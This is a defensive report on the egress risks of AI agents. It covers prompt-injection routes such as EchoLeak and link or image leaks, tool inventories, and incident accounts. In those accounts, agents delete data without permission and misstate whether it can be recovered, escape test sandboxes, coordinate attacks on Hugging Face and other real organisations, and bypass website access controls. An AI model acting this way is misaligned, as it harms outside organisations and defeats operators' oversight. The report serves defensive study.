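# When AI Agents Send Data or Act Outward: Limiting the Risk and Deciding When a Person Must Approve

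## Agents, outward actions and human review: the basics

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and takes some of the steps without a person. A tool is ordinary software that can be run at the model's request, such as a mail program, a database search or a payment system. A chatbot without tools only produces text, and nothing else changes until a person acts on it. An agent can send the message, upload the file or move the money itself, and some of these effects can't be fully reversed. Whoever deploys an agent therefore has to decide beforehand what it may do alone and what needs a person's approval.

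Definitions of "agent" vary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) finds no consensus on the term in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a looser definition in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how its customers use agents. The study treats any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. This definition suits questions of risk better, since even a program that looks up one order and sends one email can disclose a secret.

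An agent's action-space and its autonomy are easy to confuse. IMDA defines action-space as the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions, and autonomy as the degree to which it can decide how to act. Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple agent that runs all day in the background has a lot. A deployer can therefore reduce an agent's action-space by taking away a tool, or reduce its autonomy by keeping the tool and requiring approval for its use.

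### The example: a shop's support agent

An invented online shop serves as an example here. Its support agent reads orders and customer emails, writes and sends replies, changes delivery addresses, issues refunds, and can send files such as invoices and return labels. The shop has given the agent written instructions, including a refund policy.

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) uses a very similar case, a human support worker who can grant refunds. The worker acts for an employer but spends the day hearing from outsiders, some of whom lie or make threats. The employer expects some of these outsiders to succeed, so other systems cap the refunds and flag suspicious emails. OpenAI advises asking what controls a human in the same job would have and giving the agent the same ones. The comparison fits the shop well because anyone with an email address can send text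 to its agent.

### One tool call, from request to effect

A language model does not run anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model outputs a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel worth €40 never arrived.

1. The shop's program sends the model the email, the shop's instructions and a list of tools, with a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts.
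2. The model responds with a request for the refund tool, together with an order number and the amount. No money has moved yet.
3. The shop's program reads the request and passes it to the payment provider, which pays the customer.
4. The program returns the outcome to the model.
5. The model requests another tool, here the one that sends email, or it finishes.

The refund happens at step 3, in software the shop controls. Between steps 2 and 3, the program can refuse the request, compare it with a limit, or hold it until a person has reviewed it. The program can also leave less to the model. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* advises developers not to make the model fill in values their code already has. If the customer has picked the order from a menu, the code can supply the order number, so the model can't name the wrong one.

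Some tool calls do not pass through this gap. Anthropic offers versions of some tools, such as web search and web page retrieval, that run on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's program is notified. A check in the shop's program would come too late, so the shop has to consider the risk when it turns on such a tool.

### Egress: data sent out and actions taken outside

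Egress is anything that leaves the environment the deployer gave the agent. It includes data, such as the text of a reply or an attached invoice, and actions that change an outside system, such as a refund made through the payment provider.

Egress is broader than data exfiltration, which Australia's Digital Transformation Agency defines in its *Key terms* as the theft or unauthorised removal or movement of data. Most egress is legitimate, including the replies that the shop bought its agent to send. Whether egress is acceptable depends partly on the trust boundary, the line between the systems and recipients that the deployer has approved and all others. The shop's payment provider is inside the boundary, while an unknown web server is outside it. The content matters too. A customer is an approved recipient of the shop's replies, but sending that customer somebody else's invoice is still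 a leak.

An agent that can only read web pages can still send data out. Opening a web address transmits that address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this by inducing a model to request an address that contains private data, which the attacker then reads in the log. IMDA treats an agent that can only read from a database as less risky than one that can write to it, because the first cannot alter the database. That reasoning is correct for the database, but it does not cover data sent out through web requests.

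In the shop, the bait could be a link to a photograph of a damaged parcel. If the agent requests the picture from an address that contains another customer's name and street, the outside server receives both, even though the agent has sent no email and filled in no form. OpenAI notes that such a request can happen in the background, while an image loads or a link preview appears, so a user may never notice. Granting an agent only "read" tools therefore does not block every way for data to leave, and web addresses are only one of several routes.

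### Four causes of a harmful action

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering account of its programming agent, Claude Code, distinguishes four reasons an agent might do something harmful. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and approves or blocks them in place of a person. This setting is now mainstream. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic was making it the default for new sessions in most plans from 14 August 2026. The four reasons apply to the shop as follows.

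- Overeager behaviour: a customer asks where a late parcel is, and the agent, trying to help, refunds the order as well.
- Honest mistake: two customers share a surname, and the agent changes the delivery address on the wrong order.
- Prompt injection: an email contains planted text that makes the agent send other customers' order histories to a stranger.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, for instance by copying the shop's passwords to an outside server so that it can keep running after the shop replaces it.

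Overeager actions are hard to spot because they involve no hostile intent and look like sensible problem-solving. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel copies of a program's code. The agent deleted branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In such cases, Anthropic's reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

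That rule needs adjusting for the shop. A programmer who uses Claude Code usually has authority over the work, so their words can authorise an action. A customer who writes to the shop has no such authority, so an agent designed to treat every customer's request as permission would be overeager. Authorisation for a refund, for example, has to come from the shop's policy.

An honest mistake differs from this because the agent has misjudged what the action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is private. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, and the branch deletion could arguably count as either.

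Prompt injection adds the risk of a deliberate attack. OpenAI describes such an attack as needing a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability an attacker could use to cause harm. The shop's inbox is a source, and its tools for sending files and paying refunds are sinks. The shop cannot remove either one entirely and still have a support agent. The planted text can look like an ordinary business email. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 example, reported to it by outside researchers, in which an email written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails on a related subject. That result covers only one email and one user request, so it is weak evidence of how often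 injections succeed in general.

Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the fourth cause, misalignment, in practice, though it tests every model for it. That statement predates the summer of 2026 and reflects what one company had noticed by then. A model that hid its aims well would also be harder to detect. A deployer would be unwise to treat the probability of misalignment as zero based on that statement.

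Anthropic concludes that the same defence, blocking the action, works in all four cases. This seems right at the moment of decision, since a blocked refund costs the shop nothing, whatever prompted it. The cause matters more when estimating how often harm will occur. Mistakes probably increase with the volume of work, while injections depend on who wants something from the shop. An attacker who finds a text that works can quickly send it again.

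### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with acceptable effort or expense. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that emails outside parties. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse when it triggers further obligations, as a contract or a sale does. The actions of the shop's tools range from easily reversible to irreversible.

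| Tool | What leaves | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing, if the database is the shop's own | Nothing to undo |
| Read a customer's email | Nothing, unless the program also loads links or images | No, if a loaded address carried data |
| Change a delivery address | A new address, which goes on to the carrier | Yes, until the parcel ships |
| Issue a refund | Money | Partly, if the customer cooperates |
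| Send a reply | The text of the reply | No, though a second email can correct it |
| Send a file | Everything in the file | No |

An action can be reversible for only a limited time, as the address change shows. Reversibility also doesn't measure the size of the harm. A reply with a clumsy greeting is as irreversible as one that reveals another customer's home address, but it does far less harm.

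In Anthropic's study of agent use, which sampled 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example. The shop can take little reassurance from the low average, because its agent sends such emails all day. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and no more than a few percent came from customer service. A Claude model also classified the actions from the context of single calls, without information on whether an action was real or part of a test. The average covers only one provider's traffic, so deployers have to count the irreversible actions in their own systems.

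### A person in, on or out of the loop

The Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the system's inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. For an agent, this means a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without any human interaction.

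The term "in the loop" doesn't specify how often the person is asked. IMDA describes some agents that need approval for every action, some that need it at significant steps, such as any payment, and some that need it only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Anthropic's study also uses the term broadly, reporting that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its manual checks found that the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

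In the same study, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In effect, they had moved from in the loop to on the loop. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety.

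That argument is stronger for programming than for the shop. Programmers can test code and restore an earlier version, so a late intervention still helps. A person on the loop can prevent harm only if there is some time between the action and the harm. The shop's clerk has that time when an address is changed, perhaps several hours before the parcel ships. Sending a file leaves no such time, so a clerk who watches a log of sent files can learn of a leak only after it has happened.

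### What may leave, and what a person must approve

Anyone who deploys such an agent has two questions to answer. The first is what the agent may send out at all. The shop can settle much of this before the agent starts work by withholding a tool or blocking a destination, so nobody has to judge those cases as they arise.

The second is which of the remaining actions a person must approve. Leaving this choice to the agent is risky because, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang note, it may be hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential. In joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), national cyber agencies assign the decision to the system's designers, according to CyberScoop. The agencies want human approval for actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, and TechInformed reports that their examples include network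 egress, system resets and the deletion of critical records.

Read literally, that would require a clerk to check every email the shop's agent writes. If the agent wrote, for example, 1,000 replies a day and each took one minute to check, the checking would take almost 17 hours of staff time daily, which may be more than the agent saves. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. The shop will have to sort the agent's actions into autonomy tiers (classes of action with one rule each) and allow some actions without approval.

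The sorting is easy at the extremes but hard where the benefit of automation is uncertain. With small refunds, for example, the shop knows roughly what a minute of a clerk's time costs but not how often the agent will pay the wrong person. The law firm A&O Shearman reports in *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* that the agencies advise organisations to put reversibility and containment of risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature. A shop without its own figures can start by following that advice, but it still needs a way to tell when the evidence justifies giving the agent more autonomy.

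## Listing the ways data and actions can leave

Before the shop can restrict its agent, or decide which actions a clerk must approve, it needs to know everything the agent can reach. Attackers look for the same information. MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *Tool Definitions* describes how an adversary may find out which tools an agent has, because the list can reveal ways to send data out, such as email, and show which agents are worth attacking. The deployer can read the same list in the agent's configuration, so it should have the list before an attacker does.

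### Four questions for each tool

The inventory has one row per tool. Each row records what the tool can read, where it can write or send, whose credentials it uses, and who can influence the text it reads. Listing where a tool can send identifies what OpenAI calls sinks, and listing who can influence the text identifies the sources.

The entry for reading should describe everything the tool can return, which is often far more than a task needs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) notes that deployers may give agents excess data so that the agents can search it for the relevant part. For example, a customer's email usually concerns one order, but if the shop's lookup tool accepts any order number, the entry should cover every customer's orders.

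For writing and sending, the possible destinations depend on who picks them. If the shop's program always replies to the address that wrote in, the reply tool can reach only that address, whereas it can reach any email address if the model fills in the recipient. Each destination also needs to be marked as inside or outside the trust boundary. According to Anthropic, the automated reviewer in Claude Code initially trusts only the code repository the user is working in, and users add other systems themselves. The shop could start with a similarly short list of trusted destinations, so that any destination nobody thought about counts as outside.

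A credential is a password, key or token that a tool presents to another system. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* warns that adversaries who get an agent to use its tools may gain privileges they would not otherwise have. For example, a customer can't log in to a shop's order database, but can send messages to an agent that does. If the agent's lookup tool uses one account for the whole shop, the database receives the same credential whichever customer the agent is serving, and will return any customer's order.

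The question about influence is the easiest to get wrong, because an internal system can hold content from outside. The shop owns its order database, but customers write the delivery notes in it. Microsoft (2025) explains that prompt injection can come from any source whose text an attacker can control or influence, including shared documents and data returned by a tool. Even a plain text file can carry an attack.

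### How an approved tool leaks data

MITRE ATLAS's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) defines this kind of leak as the use of an agent's write-capable tools to send data to an adversary. The tool's inputs carry the sensitive information to a place the adversary controls, such as an inbox, a document or a server, as part of an action that looks legitimate. MITRE's examples include sending emails, editing documents, updating customer records and generating images or videos.

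Such a leak has three steps. Private data enters the model's context, which is the text the model works from. Something then prompts a transfer, and an approved tool carries it out. In the shop, the lookup tool returns a customer's name and street, another person's email includes a request for them, and the reply tool sends them. Each tool works as the shop intended, and the agent is allowed to use the reply tool, so a check on that permission would not catch the leak.

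A tool can also be malicious. MITRE notes that an attacker can tamper with one tool so that it changes the inputs and destination of another, legitimate tool. A shop that adds a free tool from an unknown developer therefore has to recheck the rows it has already filled in.

The same mechanism can cause harmful actions instead of leaks. MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers adversaries who use an agent's tools to destroy files or data. Microsoft also describes an agent that sends its user's colleagues links to fraudulent sites. These messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. Emails from the shop's agent to its customers would pass those checks too.

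MITRE's definition requires an adversary to receive the data, but the three steps can happen without one because an agent can also start a transfer on its own initiative. A disclosed flaw in a Microsoft product illustrates a leak to an adversary, and Anthropic's incident log has several examples of leaks that an agent started itself.

### EchoLeak: a leak with an attacker

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office programs such as Word and Outlook, and it can search its user's email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that researchers at the security firm Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in the assistant in January 2025. Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and Aim published its findings on 11 June under the name EchoLeak.

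SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attack, which starts when an outsider emails an employee about an ordinary office matter, such as onboarding new staff. The employee never has to open the email. When the employee later asks Copilot about onboarding, Copilot finds the message and follows the email's instructions to collect sensitive information from earlier chats and send it to the attacker's server. According to Infosecurity Magazine, anything in Copilot's context could leave this way.

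Several safeguards should have stopped the attack on Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier meant to detect prompt injection, but it let the attackers' email through because the email was worded as if for the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Copilot also had filters for links and images, and a content security policy, which limits which sites a page may load material from. The researchers found ways round these too. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral attribute the attack to this chain of bypasses, which an outsider without an account could set off with a single email.

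Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that a widely used product had a route for data to leave, but not that anyone lost data through it.

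The case also shows that the inventory needs rows for the programs that display the agent's output. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the planted text made Copilot put the private data into a web address in its answer, a method he had already seen in a dozen other products. Copilot needed no tool for sending email or files, so a list of its tools would have shown an assistant that searches mail and answers its own user, with no outside recipient.

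### Leaks without an attacker

In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent that needed to share a script for debugging prepared a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a public code-sharing page. Anthropic's reviewer treats this as data exfiltration because the user may consider the script confidential. Unlike in EchoLeak, nobody had planted hostile text, so even the best classifier for such text would have found none. GitHub is also a reputable site that many programmers use every day.

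In another case from the log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster where it did not belong. An inventory that recorded only whether data leaves the company would have missed this. Another agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens it could use. The credentials column must therefore include credentials the agent could find, as well as those the deployer gave it.

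Actions can go wrong in the same way. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job might have belonged to someone else. An agent could make the same mistake when a customer of the shop writes "cancel my order" while two orders are open.

These are cases one company selected from its own records, and they all come from programming. Baek and colleagues, at the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, tested work closer to the shop's. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker, including one for a refund agent with access to a database, files and email. They sorted the failures they were looking for into five kinds, which would look like this in the shop:

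- Data awareness: the agent pastes a password from an internal note into a reply.
- Audience awareness: it sends the warehouse's comments about a customer to that customer.
- Policy compliance: it emails a document that the shop's rules reserve for staff.
- Data minimisation: it retrieves a customer's whole order history to answer a question about one parcel.
- Access-boundary awareness: it opens staff records while looking for an invoice.

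None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks, and they often completed a task but mishandled data along the way. A shop that checks only whether customers got the right answer would miss those failures. The test can't show how often these failures happen in real deployments, because another language model played the users, most of the tools ran on mock servers, and some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation. The institutes also found gaps in how their automated judges interpreted the criteria.

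### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules help a deployer spot dangers in an inventory. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because models follow instructions in the text they read and can't reliably tell where those instructions came from. The three capabilities can come from different tools that are harmless separately. A single tool can also provide all three, as did a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read publicly filed reports, access private code and publish proposed changes.

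Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this from stolen data to harmful actions. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of the following within a session: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check.

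The shop's agent has all three, and it can't do its job without reading strangers' emails (A) and looking up orders (B). For an email assistant, Meta suggests controlling C by allowing new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Controlling C is the most workable choice for the shop too, although it can hardly treat all its customers as trusted recipients when they are strangers. A narrower rule, which lets a reply go only to the customer whose order it concerns, would suit the shop better.

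Willison welcomed the rule but objected to one part of it in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram had labelled every pair of properties "safe", and he argued that an agent that takes untrustworthy input and can change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule more coherent, but the rule then depends heavily on what counts as sensitive. An agent that reads customers' emails and pays refunds, with no access to personal data, should count as having all three properties because the payment system is sensitive. A deployer who took B to mean personal data would conclude that the same agent needs no supervision.

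Neither rule covers harm that occurs without an attacker. Suppose the agent that prepared the GitHub Gist command had read only its own company's code. It would have had private data and a way to send it out but no untrusted content, so the trifecta would have been incomplete. The Rule of Two would also have allowed it. One of Meta's examples is a programming agent with this combination, B and C, which its developers want to run with few human interventions. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't cover. Another example of harm without an attacker is a refund that an agent grants too readily to an honest customer.

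An agent that fails the rules needs supervision or fewer capabilities, but an agent can pass them and still publish a confidential script or delete the wrong job.

### Routes that are easy to miss

Images and links that load automatically can leak data even when a message goes only to a trusted recipient. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it loaded from outside servers, and the requests could carry links that let an attacker download the user's files. Chat programs create a similar route when they fetch a pasted link to show a preview, as Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Slack, a workplace chat program, lets the apps that post messages turn these previews off.

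Search queries can also carry data out. In September 2025 a researcher showed that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a note-taking program, put a list of clients into a web search. The search tool accepted full web addresses as well as search terms, so the data could reach a server the attacker chose. Even an ordinary search sends its terms to the search company, so if the shop's agent looked up a customer's street to check the spelling, the search company would receive the street name.

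An agent can publish data while doing what looks like internal work. If it can write to a public code repository, it can disclose anything in its context. When it edits a shared document, it sends the new text to everyone with access, perhaps including a supplier invited last year. The inventory should list a document's readers as its destinations, because the folder's name is a poor guide to who can open the document.

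Approved destinations can also change owners. Salesforce limited the sites from which its Agentforce product could load images, but one approved domain had expired. Security researchers registered that domain and showed that text submitted through a public web form could make the agent send sales contacts' email addresses there. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

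Data goes to logs and to the model without the agent choosing to send it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, includes logs among the places where keys and tokens can leak. If the shop's program logs every tool call with an outside monitoring company, that company also receives the customers' addresses. The model provider receives even more, because the program sends it the customer's email before the agent does anything. Both transfers belong on the list, even if a contract allows them.

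An agent can send data to another agent and be influenced by what comes back. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to a second agent, the second one receives the task as if it were a user's message, so whatever the first agent asks looks authorised. The second agent may also read planted text while it works, and that text can affect the results it returns. The inventory therefore needs to include the second agent's tools. If the shop's agent could ask a marketing agent for help, and the marketing agent could post on social media, the shop's customer data could reach the public.

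An agent can also reveal a private fact through the options it chooses. *AgentTell* (2026) tested web-browsing agents that knew a secret about their user. Each agent had an instruction to protect the user's privacy, and the websites offered a general option that would complete the task without revealing anything. Across 7,630 sessions, the agents picked the option matching the secret 61.1% of the time. They picked the same option only 1.2% of the time when the secret was a different one, so they were evidently choosing based on the secret. The test websites offered options built around the secrets, and options on real websites may not match a user's secrets so closely. Still, a shop agent rebooking a delivery on a carrier's website might select "recipient in hospital" when "other" would have been enough. Microsoft describes the smallest leak of this kind, in which an observer learns a single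 yes or no from whether the agent calls a tool.

### The shop's inventory

The table below assumes a simple first version of the shop's agent. Its tools use shop-wide accounts, the model fills in email recipients, and the shop has not yet restricted anything. The last three rows cover routes other than tools.

| Tool or route | What it can read | Where it can write or send | Whose credentials | Who can influence the text |
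|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Every order, with names, addresses and delivery notes | Only the model's context | Shop's database account | Customers, through delivery notes |
| Read a customer's email | The whole support inbox | Any web server, if images or links load | Shop's mailbox | Anyone with an email address |
| Send a reply | The context | Any email address | Shop's mailbox | Anyone whose text is in the context |
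| Change a delivery address | The order's current address | Order database, then the carrier | Shop's database account | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Issue a refund | The order's payment record | Payment provider, then the customer | Shop's payment account | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Send a file | Every invoice and return label | Any email address | Shop's file store and mailbox | Customers, through names and notes on invoices, and anyone whose text is in the context |
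| Clerk's screen | The agent's drafts and the emails it shows | Any web server, if images load | The clerk's login | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Activity log | Every tool call and its result | Monitoring company | Shop's monitoring account | Anyone whose text is in the context |
| Model provider | The whole context | Provider's servers | Shop's account with the provider | Anyone whose text is in the context |

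The rows have to be read together. In one session, the lookup and reply tools can send any customer's address to any inbox, even though the lookup tool can't send anything out and the reply tool can't open the database. The survey calls such combinations tool-chain attacks, in which harmless tools together move data out of the system. "Any email address" is probably the most dangerous entry in the table, and it appears only because the model fills in the recipient. The file tool can also send to any email address, and it has access to every customer's invoices.

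The inventory also goes out of date. Microsoft (2025) warned developers that a tool can change after a user approves it and then do things its maker did not originally declare. The shop should record the version it approved and recheck the tool's row when the supplier releases a new version.

A new model or agent framework (the software that runs the model and its tools) should get the same treatment, even if the list of tools doesn't change. *AgentCIScope* (2026) ran agents on 936 tasks and found that leakage varied substantially with both the model and the framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, while GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own framework. Repeated runs exposed leaks that the first run missed, so a team testing a new version should run each test case several times.

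## How often agents have caused harm outside their bounds

The shop's inventory lists what could leak, but not how likely a leak is or how much harm it would do. To estimate both, the shop has to start from cases in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. Public cases since July 2025 give a fair idea of how bad the harm can get, but a much poorer idea of how often it happens. Many of the best-documented cases come from AI companies' own tests, some of which ran without the safeguards that customers get.

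### Replit: a deletion that could be reversed

Replit sells a programming agent that builds software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a user who had founded another company, reported on X that the agent had deleted a database without permission. The agent told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but the deletion could be reversed using saved checkpoints, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* In response, Replit made the agent search the company's documentation so that it would tell users correctly how to restore their work.

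The agent was supposed to get Lemkin's permission before deleting anything, but it was technically able to delete without it. The lasting damage was small only because the checkpoints existed. The agent's own account of the damage was wrong, so a deployer who wants to know how severe a deletion would be should test recovery beforehand.

This kind of recovery works for data the deployer controls. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells software for rolling back agents' changes, told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions outside a company are harder to undo.

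### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's platform, where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its customer products to measure the most the models could do.

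The agents were supposed to be confined to a sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. It had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software from an internal server. They exploited flaws in that server to reach the internet, found login credentials that other people had left exposed, and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets), obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

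Hugging Face, the victim, reports in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it discovered the attack through a monitoring system in which language models sort security alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. It found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack.

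OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert the day before. It had received earlier signals:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the software server. They took it offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

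The new breakout began the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. After 20 July it blocked ExploitGym altogether and cut the test environment's network access, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. The weeks before the breach matter as much as the breach to a deployer estimating severity, because an alert reduces the damage only if somebody stops the agent.

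OpenAI also invited outside investigators, who spent six days on its premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

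The breach is probably better counted as one failure with 700 participants than as a failure rate among the tens of thousands of agents the tests launched. That rate would be a little over 2% if the total had been 30,000, for example, but the agents did not fail independently. One of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board, where the others could get them. The shop would face the same problem if it ran many copies of its agent on one order database, because a single planted delivery note could affect every copy that read it.

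The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Both trace the behaviour to tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents in ordinary deployments also meet impossible tasks. For example, a customer may ask for an invoice that doesn't exist, so the shop should test how its agent responds.

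OpenAI classes the episode as misalignment, which Anthropic had not yet seen cause harm in practice when it described auto mode. Many agents joined the attack even though they had noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their task, so an honest mistake does not explain their behaviour well.

The outside investigation was limited because OpenAI could redact non-public information and the transcripts were very long. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the account of the damage still depends on the two companies involved.

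### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total.

Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional network. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

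The most serious damage came from four runs in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems, though it had not known the company existed. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

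The earliest of these breaches happened in April, and Anthropic found them on 24 July. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these breaches would probably be missing from every public count. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations, notified the organisations and promised to monitor test transcripts and suppliers more closely.

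Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection, which people had left in place. It is less convincing for the four runs that continued after Claude had recognised a real company. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

The review is unusual because it reports the total number of runs as well as the number of harmful ones. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. This is a minimum, since it includes only the runs that the reviewers recognised as harmful. A low rate per run can still mean a lot of damage, because the harmful package came from a single run but reached 15 systems.

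### Cases that came to light months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed the access controls on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case became public in September. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found. The portal's operator had set the boundary that the agent crossed, and the harm appears to have been limited to the disclosure of non-public files.

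The Medicare portal was one of many websites involved. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, relaying the BBC's account of OpenAI's disclosures, reports that the agents first looked for authorised sources of public information, and that some then tried to get past websites' protections. The sites included those of the US Census Bureau, the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). OpenAI said the government data was public, but agents republished some of the SEC's data on another site, which nobody had intended. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations.

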